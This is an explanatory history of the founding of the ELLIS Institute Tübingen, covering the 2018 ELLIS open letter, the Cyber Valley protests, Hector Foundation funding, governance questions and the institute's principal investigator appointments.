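# Founding and early history of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

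## The European network and the scientist behind the institute

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a non-profit institute for artificial intelligence research in the south-west German state of Baden-Württemberg. It began work on 1 July 2023 under the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, and the private Hector Foundation was its main funder. It was the first institute of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that researchers set up in 2018 because they feared Europe was losing its best people in the field.

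### The open letter of 2018

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. By 2018 American technology companies wanted far more people with this skill than they could find at home, so they looked in European universities. An open letter of 24 April 2018, which ELLIS (2018) still publishes with later additions, first proposed ELLIS. The signatories wrote that US companies were continuously courting virtually all of the top people at Europe's few strong centres. Many of the best labs and doctoral places were in North America, and much basic research had moved into companies, which paid better and gave their scientists considerable freedom.

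The professors were particularly worried about who would teach the next generation. If the trend continued, "there's not going to be anybody left in academia" to do it, the Milan computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi told Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, that December. In a later position paper, ELLIS also blamed conditions inside the universities: uncompetitive salaries, heavy teaching loads, rigid rules about working with industry or starting a company, and good groups scattered too thinly across the continent.

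The letter gives no count of departures, and the people describing the problem were also asking for money to solve it. There is better evidence for the gap in investment. According to European Commission figures cited by Science|Business, investment in AI in 2016 was between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion in Europe, almost €10 billion in Asia and €18 billion in the United States.

The signatories wanted governments to jointly found a new organisation modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which operates across six European sites. Each partner country would provide a lab at one of its strongest academic locations. They estimated that each lab would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million during the first ten years, roughly the size of a major institute of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research.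 They wanted to start within the year because existing funding routes were too slow.

Much of the letter is about terms of employment. Researchers could divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company lab, and could found start-ups on their own inventions, with ELLIS keeping only a modest share. A young scientist could rise from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor without leaving. In the additions, the organisers explained that they would keep standards up by having committees of peers from other countries choose the fellows, so that nobody could come under political pressure from colleagues at home.

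CLAIRE, a group of AI researchers with a different plan, published its own letter on 18 June 2018, calling for investment in all of AI, not only the parts that learn from data. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, one of its founders, Professor Hoos, described a central institute hosting up to 800 researchers, with a wider network around it. The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals, but the difference mattered for Tübingen because under the ELLIS plan, a small town with a strong research community could hope for its own institute.

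### A network before any institute

In Montreal on 6 December 2018, at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, the group announced a professional association to build ELLIS. The founding announcement (ELLIS, 2018) lists Schölkopf, Cordelia Schmid, Sepp Hochreiter and Max Welling among the founders. The German science news service idw dates the initiative to the end of 2018 and the formal society to 2019. Supporters included Bosch, Porsche and Siemens, but also Amazon, Facebook and Google, so some of the firms doing the recruiting were among the first backers. Schölkopf accepted this because, as he told Science|Business, the companies would headhunt through ELLIS but "they would do that anyway". He preferred that students do their internships in Europe.

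The association had no public money yet. The scientists told Science|Business that they would start small, with companies sponsoring a few doctoral posts and fellowships. Over the next two years, they built the part of the plan that did not require a treaty.

The research programmes came first, in September 2019. Each connects researchers at different institutions who work on one theme, such as health, climate or the theory of learning. ELLIS copied the format from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. CIFAR's machine learning fellows meet at two workshops and receive CAN$30,000 a year to spend as they like. ELLIS credited that small network with bringing about a national AI strategy and three new institutes in Canada, and clearly hoped for a similar result.

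Seventeen ELLIS units followed in December 2019, in ten European countries and Israel. A unit is a group of ELLIS researchers, usually at an existing university or research institute. To qualify, it had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, including €300,000 a year for shared activities such as exchange visits and workshops. In slides from April 2021, ELLIS (2021) dated the launch of 30 units to September 2020 and listed the shared PhD programme under December of that year. Students in that programme have supervisors in two countries.

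Together the first 17 units pledged more than €200 million over five years, or about €40 million a year for the whole network. That was not much more than the letter had proposed for one mature lab. The money was the units' own, and some of it presumably paid for research that the hosts would have done anyway. The European Union added €12 million through a call for networks of AI centres.

In its position paper, ELLIS called the path to the intergovernmental organisation "more complex" and listed other ways forward, including philanthropists and wealthy regions that might act faster than national governments. Baden-Württemberg was the obvious candidate. It had already reserved substantial funds for an institute, and its premier, Winfried Kretschmann, had endorsed the points in the open letter, including the guest houses for visiting scientists. ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue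 a call to action* records that he and his science minister also met researchers from ten countries at a palace in Stuttgart. Bavaria and the Valencia region in Spain had made similar public commitments.

### Why Tübingen

In *Verkübelt und verkabelt* (2023), Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, cultural researchers at the University of Tübingen, trace the idea of a large AI site in Tübingen and Stuttgart to discussions inside the Max Planck Society around 2008. Tübingen had a dense group of biology and neuroscience institutes, and people who wanted to build artificial neural networks took inspiration from the brain. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik mention no particular strength in computing there. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) followed in 2011, with sites in both cities. Schölkopf is one of its directors.

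Several researchers who began their careers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) became professors at the university next door. The two institutions later founded the Tübingen AI Center, one of five national centres for AI research. In November 2025 the state handed over a new building of 6,400 square metres. According to MPI-IS, scientists from both institutions now work there.

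ELLIS relied on MPI-IS from the start. Its organisers modelled the shared PhD programme on two that MPI-IS already ran, one with ETH Zurich and one with Cambridge. The press contact on the founding announcement also worked at MPI-IS.

Cyber Valley, a research and business cluster, started in December 2016. The University of Tübingen's *Cyber Valley* lists the founding partners as the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, and companies including Bosch, BMW, Porsche and Amazon. According to state figures that Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik obtained in November 2022, Baden-Württemberg had by then put about €165 million into the initiative since 2016 and set aside another €180 million for buildings.

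Amazon announced in October 2017 that it would join Cyber Valley. It promised 100 skilled jobs at a research centre in Tübingen and, according to the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, €420,000 a year for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik write that the organisers wanted one of the big American companies partly for its know-how and infrastructure, but mainly because having such a partner would show that the young cluster was important.

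### The protests against Cyber Valley

Amazon also gave opponents something to organise against. In Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*, a loose alliance recalls holding its first rally, "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge", on 6 July 2018. The left-wing daily Junge Welt reprinted the call to the rally in *Dokumentiert* (2018). The organisers complained that the state, the universities and industry had declared the valley an AI zone without any public discussion, and that politics, science and business were becoming too closely entangled.

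On the evening of 29 November, students occupied a lecture hall at the university. They stayed into December and used the hall for talks, workshops and panel discussions, according to the peace organisation DFG-VK (2021). The European Students' Union declared its support in a resolution, *BM75* (2018), on 6 December, the same day Schölkopf and his colleagues launched ELLIS in Montreal.

The activists objected to Amazon's influence partly because they saw the company as a collector of personal data that made money from secret algorithms. The students also wanted a say in the university's decisions, better core funding and openness about externally funded research. These demands were connected because a university short of core funding has more reason to accept a company's terms. Residents also worried about rents in a town where housing was already scarce.

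The second objection concerned weapons and surveillance. The students asked for a strong "civil clause", a rule that commits a university to non-military research. Cyber Valley's coordinator, Tamara Almeyda, answered that "we do not do military research" and added that many of the scientists campaigned against it. The university said the same on its website, pointing to its existing civil clause and the rules of the Max Planck Society. Both replies appear in a study by Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2020), a Tübingen group that monitors military policy. The group was among the critics, and the replies did not convince it. A civil clause can govern what research a university sets out to do, but anyone, including armies, can use published methods. Much of the protesters' concern was about how the research might later be used.

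Some of the researchers thought the critics had a point about secrecy, or at least about poor communication. Philipp Hennig, a machine learning professor who had arrived for his lecture to find the building occupied, wrote in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), "We had never made an effort to tell them." Cyber Valley set up a Public Advisory Board to examine the ethical and social side of project proposals. The board could make recommendations, but according to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik it was not to have any insight into the companies' own research, which the protesters suspected most.

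Accounts of the occupation differ a little. The board's spokesperson, Regina Ammicht Quinn, remembers general fears but no concrete demands, whereas Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik cite a list of demands that the occupiers posted on 1 December 2018. Their article is the fullest history of the dispute, but it is not fully independent, because Thiemeyer curated a museum exhibition that Cyber Valley counts among its responses to the protests.

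The town had to decide whether to sell Amazon a plot of land. In the University of Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019), the rector, Bernd Engler, urged local politicians to agree and warned that nobody could foresee the consequences of a refusal. The council voted for the sale on 14 November 2019, after ejecting activists who had disrupted the meeting. The protests then faded, partly because of the pandemic, and Amazon opened its centre in February 2023. By then it had also moved closer to basic research. According to the Max Planck Society's *Science Hub*, Amazon launched a joint programme with the society in Tübingen in May 2022 and paid just under €700,000 in the first year. The programme's subjects included causality, Schölkopf's field.

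### Bernhard Schölkopf

Schölkopf was born in Stuttgart in 1968 and grew up in a village south of the city. He studied physics and mathematics, with philosophy on the side, and came to machine learning through quantum mechanics. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019), he explained that physics had seemed to offer an objective account of the world, but quantum mechanics made the observer part of that account again. This led him to study how an observer finds structure in the world.

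He became known for his work on kernel methods. Many older learning algorithms can separate two groups of data only with a straight line. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two items are. An algorithm that uses these scores can draw curved boundaries and handle data that are not lists of numbers, such as texts or molecules. The Hector Fellow Academy's *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Schölkopf* credits him with showing that a large range of algorithms can be extended this way. He has been a fellow of that academy since 2018, well before the Hector Foundation funded the institute.

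Schölkopf's later work is about cause and effect. A program can detect that two quantities vary together without determining whether changing one would change the other. An experimenter can settle this by intervening. In *Don't chase after the Americans*, a late 2023 interview with Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, Schölkopf said that when nobody can intervene, it may be enough that conditions change by themselves. His team used this idea to search data from the Kepler space telescope and found planets around other stars.

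Schölkopf co-founded both Cyber Valley and ELLIS, and he has also worked in industry. Cyber Valley's *Prof. Bernhard Schölkopf* lists senior roles at Amazon and Amazon Web Services, and he had worked at Amazon the year before the 2019 interview. Asked then whether offers from technology companies tempted him, he said that they were all recruiting and that some of their labs were amazingly attractive, but that none had ever matched the stability of a university. He suspected that many of the most surprising developments came out of academia because tenure gives people "complete freedom, stability and independence". He particularly praised the Max Planck system, which he described as driven only by science.

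This argument works well for someone who already has a Max Planck directorship, but less well for a 30-year-old on a short contract. The ELLIS founders knew this, which is why they had asked for permanent posts early in a career. In the same interview, three years before ChatGPT, Schölkopf dismissed everything to do with superintelligence as hype "at this point".

By 2023 the question was whether European academics could still compete, given the cost of training a large language model. Schölkopf saw three options. Researchers could train a model from scratch, but that took more computing power than a university or even a Max Planck institute had. They could adapt an existing model to particular problems, or use OpenAI's or Google's systems through an interface. He didn't pick one of these as Europe's strategy, but said that Europe should not just chase the Americans and should make sure that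 innovation also happened at home. He didn't specify what kind of innovation.

He said that the best graduates used to want a career in science, but many now wanted to work in a top industrial lab, so a region had to offer academic research, company labs and start-ups close together. Cyber Valley was meant to do that locally. He described the new institute's purpose as connecting Tübingen with places such as Cambridge and Zurich, for example through doctoral students with supervisors in two countries, which he thought America could not offer in the same way.

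## What the funding agreements and announcements promised

The institute was promised in December 2020 and operating by July 2023. The record of how this happened consists mainly of press releases from the people who funded the institute or were going to run it. These are good evidence for dates, names and headline sums, but none includes a payment schedule or any conditions the funder set.

### The pledge of December 2020

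On 17 December 2020 the Hector Foundation agreed to provide up to €100 million over ten years to expand ELLIS in Tübingen. Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the German software company SAP, had set up the foundation and ran it. ELLIS (2020) announced that the money would pay for "Hector Endowed ELLIS Fellowships", posts for leading machine learning researchers, and that these would be a "decisive building block" for an institute. At this point the foundation had promised to fund researchers, and ELLIS hoped to build the institute around them.

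The news came at the online launch of the AI Breakthrough Hub, a plan by the federal and state governments to expand the Tübingen AI Center and the research and start-ups around it. Chancellor Angela Merkel and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission attended. According to the Max Planck Society's *A boost for artificial intelligence*, the plan was to set aside several hundred million euros in the coming years. That total included Hector's private gift of €100 million, so most of the money was probably public. The governments wanted more computing power, a fellowship scheme for visiting scientists, a coding school and more research on medical uses of AI.

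In his published remarks, Kretschmann, the state's premier, welcomed the gift as support for training top AI scientists in Cyber Valley and did not mention an institute. Schölkopf spoke as a co-founder of ELLIS and did not yet have a title at the planned institute.

### The agreement of January 2022

In December 2021 the state of Baden-Württemberg approved more than €180 million for new buildings on the Cyber Valley campus in Tübingen. The finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, wanted to make the state "the California of Europe". Cyber Valley announced that the campus would also house a planned ELLIS institute.

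Hector, Schölkopf, Kretschmann, the science minister Theresia Bauer and the university's rector, Bernd Engler, took part in the signing ceremony for the funding agreement on 27 January 2022 at the Neues Schloss, a palace in Stuttgart. According to the joint announcement on idw (2022), the foundation would now fund the institute itself, with a total of €100 million over the next ten years rather than "up to" that amount. The state promised another €25 million and agreed to provide premises and administration. It is unclear whether the €25 million was meant to cover the premises and administration or whether the state would provide these in addition.

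The €25 million was a modest addition for the state, about 7 per cent of its total commitment to Cyber Valley. Bauer put that total at around €372 million, including the new buildings and the institute, in the premier's office announcement, *Vereinbarung zur Gründung eines ELLIS Instituts am Standort Tübingen* (Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2022).

Hector said that AI was becoming a key technology for medicine, manufacturing, climate protection and transport, and that Germany should play an important role in the research. In the German version he added "and especially Baden-Württemberg". Kretschmann promised a research "El Dorado" that would attract the stars of the field and young scientists.

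Schölkopf was to be the founding director. He thanked Hector for the chance to talk at length about how future systems would learn from observations, and at the opening two years later he spoke of their friendship. The gift seems to have owed much to their relationship.

### The start of work and the official opening

By the summer of 2023 the institute was a company with an advisory board. In the last week of June the board approved a start on 1 July, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Top European location for artificial intelligence*. The ELLIS network's directory entry, *Institute Tübingen*, gives 1 July as the date of establishment, but the company must have existed a little earlier, since its board had already approved the start.

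Schölkopf became scientific director, a title he still holds, and Volker Maria Geiß became interim managing director for the start-up phase. Petra Olschowski, by then the science minister, announced no new money but said that Hector's donation would make the institute competitive with the research departments of the major AI companies.

Olschowski officially opened the institute on 21 June 2024, almost a year after it had started work and eight months after the announcement of its first four research groups. The ceremony closed the Cyber Valley Days, a week of events in Tübingen and Stuttgart. The new commitment that day came from Cyber Valley, the wider cluster, which announced that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was joining it. The organisers repeated the figure of €100 million for the institute.

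Colleagues from CIFAR in Canada came to Tübingen for the institute's opening. The speakers at a closed workshop included Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Léon Bottou of Meta, as well as the ELLIS founders Max Welling and Sepp Hochreiter. Uwe Bleich, speaking for the Hector Foundation, stressed that the institute would let scientists concentrate on the essentials through fundamental research. In its account of the week, the institute called Geiß its CEO and did not mention an interim role.

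Tobias Leismann has since taken over as managing director. He trained as an astrophysicist and held senior posts at Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation, and at the space technology company constellr. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Managing Director* describes his task as creating the best environment for researchers and ensuring that their work has an impact on society and the digital economy.

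### A company without named owners

The institute is a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status. Shareholders own it, as they own any GmbH, but it must spend its money on its charitable purpose and cannot pay them profits. The funder is also a gGmbH, based in the town of Weinheim according to *Hector Stiftung II gGmbH*, an entry in the University of Tübingen's research database.

The press releases do not name the institute's shareholders, who under German company law normally appoint and dismiss the managing directors and can give them instructions. An older version of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's legal notice (*Impressum*) does not name them either. It gives a registration number at the Stuttgart court and lists Schölkopf and Geiß as the company's representatives.

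Official reports rule out the state and the University of Tübingen as direct owners of the institute. *Beteiligungsbericht 2025 des Landes Baden-Württemberg* (Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg, 2025) lists the state's holdings at the end of 2024, which included Cyber Valley GmbH, the company that runs the cluster, but not the institute. The science ministry, which must report the universities' company shareholdings to the state parliament every year, listed none for the University of Tübingen as of 1 March 2026 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Bericht des Ministeriums für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst zu Beschlüssen des Landtags*, 2026). The Hector Foundation, the Max Planck Society and the ELLIS association are all plausible owners, but that is a guess.

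As a result, the public learns less about the institute than about its neighbour. Every year the finance ministry publishes a report with key figures from the accounts of companies in which the state holds shares, and it usually lists the members of their supervisory bodies too. The institute receives €25 million from the state but does not appear in that report. Like every German limited company, it must file its own accounts, but these need not explain how it divides money between research groups.

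The advisory board's powers are also unclear. German law does not require a company of this size to have such a board, so its powers depend on the articles of association. The board's approval of the start in June 2023 suggests that it could have delayed the start and so had more than an advisory role. The announcement does not name the board's members or specify whether the board also approves budgets or appointments.

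### How far €125 million goes

The foundation's €100 million and the state's €25 million total €125 million, or €12.5 million a year if spread evenly over ten years. The institute planned for up to 15 principal investigators (PIs), who each lead an independent research group. With 15 groups, each would get about €0.83 million a year before deducting central costs such as administration and shared computing.

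This is only an illustration. The ten years may apply only to the foundation's money, since *Bericht des Ministeriums für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst zum Staatshaushaltsplan 2025/2026* (Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg, 2024) gives no clear period for the state's €25 million. The foundation's money alone would come to €10 million a year, or about €0.67 million for each of 15 groups. The institute also began with only four groups, so it could spend more on each of them or save money for later. At 2 per cent annual inflation, the tenth year's share would buy about a sixth less than the first year's.

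The institute's €12.5 million a year is well below the €30 million a year that the 2018 open letter envisaged for a mature lab, but about eight times the minimum that ELLIS asked its units to invest each year. It is also less than the funding of the institute's public neighbour, the Tübingen AI Center. According to the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg, the center now has permanent funding of just under €20 million a year, half from the federal government and half from the state.

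Olschowski's comparison with the big companies therefore has limits. The institute might compete with them on freedom and, for some researchers, on working conditions, but it could hardly compete on computing power, where Schölkopf himself thought even a Max Planck institute fell short.

Some announcements make the money sound more permanent than it is. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023) calls it a "100 Mio EUR endowment". An endowment is usually capital that an institution invests, spending only the returns. At a 4 per cent return, €100 million would provide €4 million a year indefinitely. The 2022 agreement provides more than twice as much each year, but only for ten years. The German release of June 2023, which appears in Cyber Valley's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute starts in Tübingen* (2023),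 uses "Spende" (donation), which fits the agreement better. The word "endowment" may have come from the title "Hector Endowed Fellow".

None of the announcements commits anyone to pay after the tenth year. The end date is uncertain, because the ten years would end in January 2032 if counted from the signing and in mid-2033 if counted from the start of work. The ten-year limit could affect recruitment well before the funding ends, because the state expected posts to last six years as a rule. A researcher who started a six-year post in 2028 would still be in it on either date.

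### The first ELLIS institute, and its building

The announcements describe the institute as either the first ELLIS institute in Europe or the first in the world. Both claims are correct, since the earlier ELLIS units were not separate institutes, and they mean nearly the same thing because ELLIS is a European network.

At the signing in 2022, Kretschmann described a European network with "exactly one fixed location", Cyber Valley. But ELLIS (2022) announced the same day that it expected similar institutes at other locations in due course, which had been the plan since the open letter. Finland has since set up its own ELLIS institute.

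The promise about the building is harder to check. In January 2022 the state intended the institute to move into "Cyber Valley III", a planned shared building at Maria-von-Linden-Straße 8. The institute's older legal notice lists its address as Hagellocher Weg 1. Its current website lists Maria-von-Linden-Straße 2, which is on the same street as the planned building but at a different number. The official address does not show where every group works or whether the institute will move again.

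### How the mission changed

In 2022 the institute's mission was mainly to attract the world's best machine learning talent and offer outstanding conditions for "pioneering basic research". The wording at the opening in June 2024 was almost the same. Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026), part of a series for the cluster's tenth anniversary, still gives this mission as the reason for founding the institute.

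The institute has changed how it describes itself. It now says its mission is "to advance pioneering AI research" and to contribute to the wider ELLIS network, and it refers to "integrating fundamental research with societal relevance". It describes attracting talent as something it has already done.

The change is smaller than it looks, because ELLIS already listed societal impact among its aims in 2022, alongside fundamental science and technical innovation. Hector had justified his gift by what AI could do for medicine and the climate, and Schölkopf hoped that basic research would lead to breakthroughs in applied fields. The new element is a list of research areas that includes AI safety and the effects of AI on society. The institute had by then hired people who worked on these subjects, so the new wording may reflect who worked there as much as a change of policy.

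None of the announcements of the four steps between 2020 and 2024 mentions AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Hector came fairly close in June 2023, when he said it was "up to us" to use AI's power for the benefit of people. Schölkopf spoke of European values. The 2022 announcement mentioned Tübingen's research on systems as robust as natural ones. This research can make AI safer, but the announcement described it as a way to build programs that keep working when a problem changes.

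ELLIS has also changed the wording of its stated aim, from "human-centered, beneficial AI" in 2022 to "human-centered, beneficial and safe AI" now. At the institute, the word "safety" first appeared in the October 2023 announcement of the first PIs, which included Jonas Geiping's group for "Safety- & Efficiency-aligned Learning".

### Private money in public research

Engler made the most direct case for private money. At the signing in 2022, he said that additional private funding "can decisively advance public research", and gave the example of the Hector Institute for Empirical Educational Research, which the university had opened with the foundation's support in 2014. He was proposing that donors add to state funding rather than replace it, and the Tübingen AI Center kept its public funding.

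Geiß said at the opening that the foundation's support meant "future-oriented freedom" for the institute. A ten-year commitment lets researchers plan further ahead than a typical project grant. ELLIS had hoped that philanthropists would act faster than national governments. Whether they did is less clear in Tübingen, where the institute started work two and a half years after the pledge and more than five years after the open letter.

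These arguments all come from people who gave the money, received it or helped arrange it. The students who occupied a lecture hall in 2018, two years before Hector's pledge, had taken the other side, demanding better core funding and openness about outside money.

Their main target was Amazon, and only part of the argument applies to a charitable foundation. The Hector Foundation does not sell AI products, and its stated aim was basic research, so there is less reason to fear it would keep results secret or steer research towards a product. Dependence on a single funder is a more serious worry here. The foundation provides four-fifths of the €125 million, and if it does not renew its support, either the state will have to provide much more money or the institute will have to shrink.

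Hector's choice also influenced how Baden-Württemberg spent its own money. In return for €100 million from the foundation, the state provided €25 million, premises and administration. This was arguably a bargain for the state, but it could be criticised for letting a private donor help decide which field of research received public money, and in which town.

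## Who was hired, and on what terms

The institute had appointed 11 PIs by the end of 2025 and 13 by the summer of 2026, out of a planned maximum of 15. Eight of the 13 came from abroad. But six had worked or studied in Tübingen before, so some of its appointments kept people in Tübingen or brought them back.

### The post

The institute looks for new principal investigators every winter. Cyber Valley's *Principal Investigators (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, a call that closed on 1 December 2023, offered up to six posts to people with a doctorate, from any area of AI. Those hired would have full academic freedom, no teaching, few administrative duties, and considerable funding for staff, equipment and running costs. They would also become Fellows or Scholars of the ELLIS society. The posts were for six years "initially", which suggests that the institute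 might extend them, but none of the calls explains how.

The job has a fairly obvious appeal for young researchers, since a PI at the institute can build a group from the start and spend nearly all day on research. Postdocs usually work in someone else's group, and new professors have to teach and often need to win grants before they can hire many people. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, one of the first four PIs, told Cyber Valley in an interview for its anniversary that it was hard to find this much freedom and money together elsewhere, and that the institute gave her a strong reason to stay in Europe. The occasion probably called for politeness, though by then she had accepted a job in another country.

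None of the calls gives a salary or a group's budget. The institute promised "world class" packages in 2023 and 2024 and has since called them "globally competitive". It links these packages to its private funding, presumably because a private employer has more room to negotiate than a public university.

The calls of 2023 to 2025 also offered, in these or similar words, "a fluid relationship with startups", which the founders of ELLIS had wanted in 2018. Some PIs have co-founded startups. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *News*, Wieland Brendel co-founded Ontic Labs, which in July 2026 secured €3 million from SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation. Maksym Andriushchenko co-founded Exponential Security Labs in June 2026. Both still lead groups at the institute.

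### What a co-appointment adds

A PI can hold a second post, either as an Independent Research Group Leader at MPI-IS or as a professor at the University of Tübingen. According to the latest call, the MPI-IS post comes with an additional research budget. MPI-IS also has a tenure-track option, in which a temporary post can become permanent if the researcher passes a review. Both co-appointments are part of the Tübingen AI Center, so the PI can also use the center's resources.

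The second post matters because the institute can't offer much job security by itself, whereas the Tübingen AI Center has permanent funding. In practice, a PI who wants a permanent job in Tübingen has to get it from a public institution. The privately funded institute uses that prospect to recruit, so its offer depends on other institutions. The calls don't specify how many PIs can get tenure at MPI-IS, or what they would have to achieve.

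A PI who takes a professorship at the university would presumably have to teach, even though the institute post involves no teaching. Cyber Valley's *Full professorships (W3) in Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems*, the university's current call for professors at the highest German grade (W3), requires a teaching statement.

### How the calls changed

Four PIs were already at work before the call for up to six posts closed, so that call was not the institute's first round of hiring. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Events & Talks* lists a scientific symposium from 31 March to 4 April 2023. In later years the institute's March symposium has been a stage of the selection, so it may have chosen the first four in the same way.

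The following year, the institute stopped stating how many positions were open. The call that Cyber Valley posted with a deadline of 15 December 2024 sought "independent Principal Investigators", and later calls have been similar. Without a set number of positions to fill, the institute can appoint several people or none, depending on the strength of that year's applicants.

The professorships changed more. In 2023 and 2024 the institute mentioned co-appointment as a full professor as a possibility for any candidate. Its October 2025 call, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, reserved this for "outstanding senior candidates". The call of 1 October 2026 added that these candidates must apply separately to the university by 15 November, four weeks before the institute's own deadline. On paper, the most secure job on offer has therefore become harder to get,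 but it may always have been rare in practice, and the institute may only have become more candid about this.

The number of chairs has also grown more slowly than the institute expected. In 2023 it wrote that the Tübingen AI Center had 14 faculty at the level of full professor and would have 25 within five years. The figure was 18 in the 2024 call and 17 in the 2026 call. These figures may not cover exactly the same group of people, but 25 by 2028 looks unlikely.

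Other terms have hardly changed since 2023. The posts still run for an initial six years and involve no teaching. Applicants send a research statement of up to three pages, a CV and references, and those who pass the first review give a talk in Tübingen. The current round closes on 13 December 2026, with talks on 8 and 9 March 2027 and decisions in April.

### The appointments

| PI | Start | Previous post | Group | Earlier work or study in Tübingen |
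|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celestine Mendler-Dünner | 1 September 2023 | Group leader, MPI-IS | Algorithms and Society | MPI-IS |
| Wieland Brendel | 1 September 2023 | Group leader, MPI-IS | Robust Machine Learning | University and MPI-IS |
| Antonio Orvieto | 20 September 2023 | Doctorate, ETH Zurich | Deep Models and Optimization | None known |
| Jonas Geiping | 15 October 2023 | Postdoc, University of Maryland | Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning | None known |
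| Frank Hutter | Announced 1 May 2024 | Professor, University of Freiburg | AutoML | None known |
| Rediet Abebe | By September 2025 | Associate professor, UC Berkeley, and junior fellow, Harvard | AI & Mechanisms | None known |
| T. Konstantin Rusch | 1 June 2025 | Postdoc, MIT | Computational Applied Mathematics & AI Lab | None known |
| Shiwei Liu | 15 July 2025 | Research fellow, Oxford | Wild, Efficient, and Innovative AI Lab | None known |
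| Maksym Andriushchenko | 1 September 2025 | Postdoc, EPFL in Lausanne | AI Safety and Alignment | Part of master's degree |
| Maximilian Dax | 1 September 2025 | Postdoc, ETH Zurich and the institute | Science and Probabilistic Intelligence | Doctorate at MPI-IS |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | 1 October 2025 | Researcher, Microsoft Research Cambridge | Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems | None known |
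| Jakob Macke | By July 2026 | Professor, University of Tübingen | Machine Learning in Science | Doctorate and professorship |
| Kashyap Chitta | By August 2026 | Postdoc, NVIDIA, working from Tübingen | Physical AI Lab | Doctorate at the university |

The dates for the first four come from the Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*, which also includes a target of "up to 15 PIs in the next years" and a promise of close collaboration with MPI-IS and the Tübingen AI Center. All five PIs who started between June and October 2025 received co-appointments as group leaders at MPI-IS, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Introducing our new Principal Investigators joining in 2025* and the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

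Abebe's start date is the least certain. The institute's programme for March 2024 listed Abebe at Harvard, and the institute named Abebe among its PIs in a social media post of 11 September 2025, preserved in an ELLIS Institute Tübingen feed. Abebe has also accepted a chair in machine learning at the University of Tübingen, a double post of the kind described in the 2023 call.

Hutter's appointment differs from the others because he also has a post at Freiburg, where he has been a full professor since 2016. When the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2024) announced his appointment, he said he would work closely with his Freiburg team. ELLIS's *Frank Hutter* lists him at both places. How he divides his time is unclear, and he may count as a whole PI in the total without working full-time in Tübingen.

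According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Chitta will also continue working at KE:SAI, a non-profit laboratory that he founded in May 2026 with Schölkopf and three others.

Most of the 13 were early in their careers, and only Hutter, Abebe and Macke were already professors. In 2022 the organisers had hoped for researchers "at all career levels", as idw reported, and Kretschmann had promised the stars of the field. The institute has mainly hired people who might become stars. A six-year post suits them better than it would suit someone who had to give up a permanent chair.

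### Who has left

Mendler-Dünner is the first PI known to have left. She moved to a professorship at ETH Zurich in September 2026, halfway through the usual six years. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *From first PI to full professor*, she remains affiliated as a Hector Endowed Fellow for another year, so a count of fellows would still include her.

Liu has most likely stayed, though his case is less clear. His group is missing from the August 2026 version of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Research Groups*, but so is that of Macke, who had only just arrived, so the list was probably incomplete. The menu on a July copy of the same page showed both groups. The Tübingen AI Center's staff list includes Liu and no longer includes Mendler-Dünner, which suggests that it is more recent than the institute's page. In the spring, Liu was still describing himself on his website as a PI at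 the institute and advertising for doctoral students.

If so, 12 PIs were leading groups at the end of 2026. Including Schölkopf, whose department at MPI-IS the institute lists among its research groups, would make 13, but in its plan the institute treated him separately, as scientific director.

The institute has two places left if it meant to recruit 15 people over the years, or three if it meant to have 15 groups at the same time. In the second case, it will also have to replace everyone who leaves. Because the plan was for "up to" 15, the institute could stop at 13 without breaking a promise.

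### Attracting people and keeping them

The politicians and funders wanted the institute to draw talent to Baden-Württemberg, and it did this well up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 11 PIs came from abroad: three from the United States, three from Switzerland and two from Britain. The eight include Dax, who was working partly in Zurich and partly at the institute.

The other three, Mendler-Dünner, Brendel and Hutter, were already in Baden-Württemberg. So were both of the PIs who joined in 2026. Macke had a chair at the university, and Chitta was working for NVIDIA from Tübingen, according to his biography in the programme of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) symposium. The institute has therefore hired no one directly from another German state, only from abroad or from within Baden-Württemberg.

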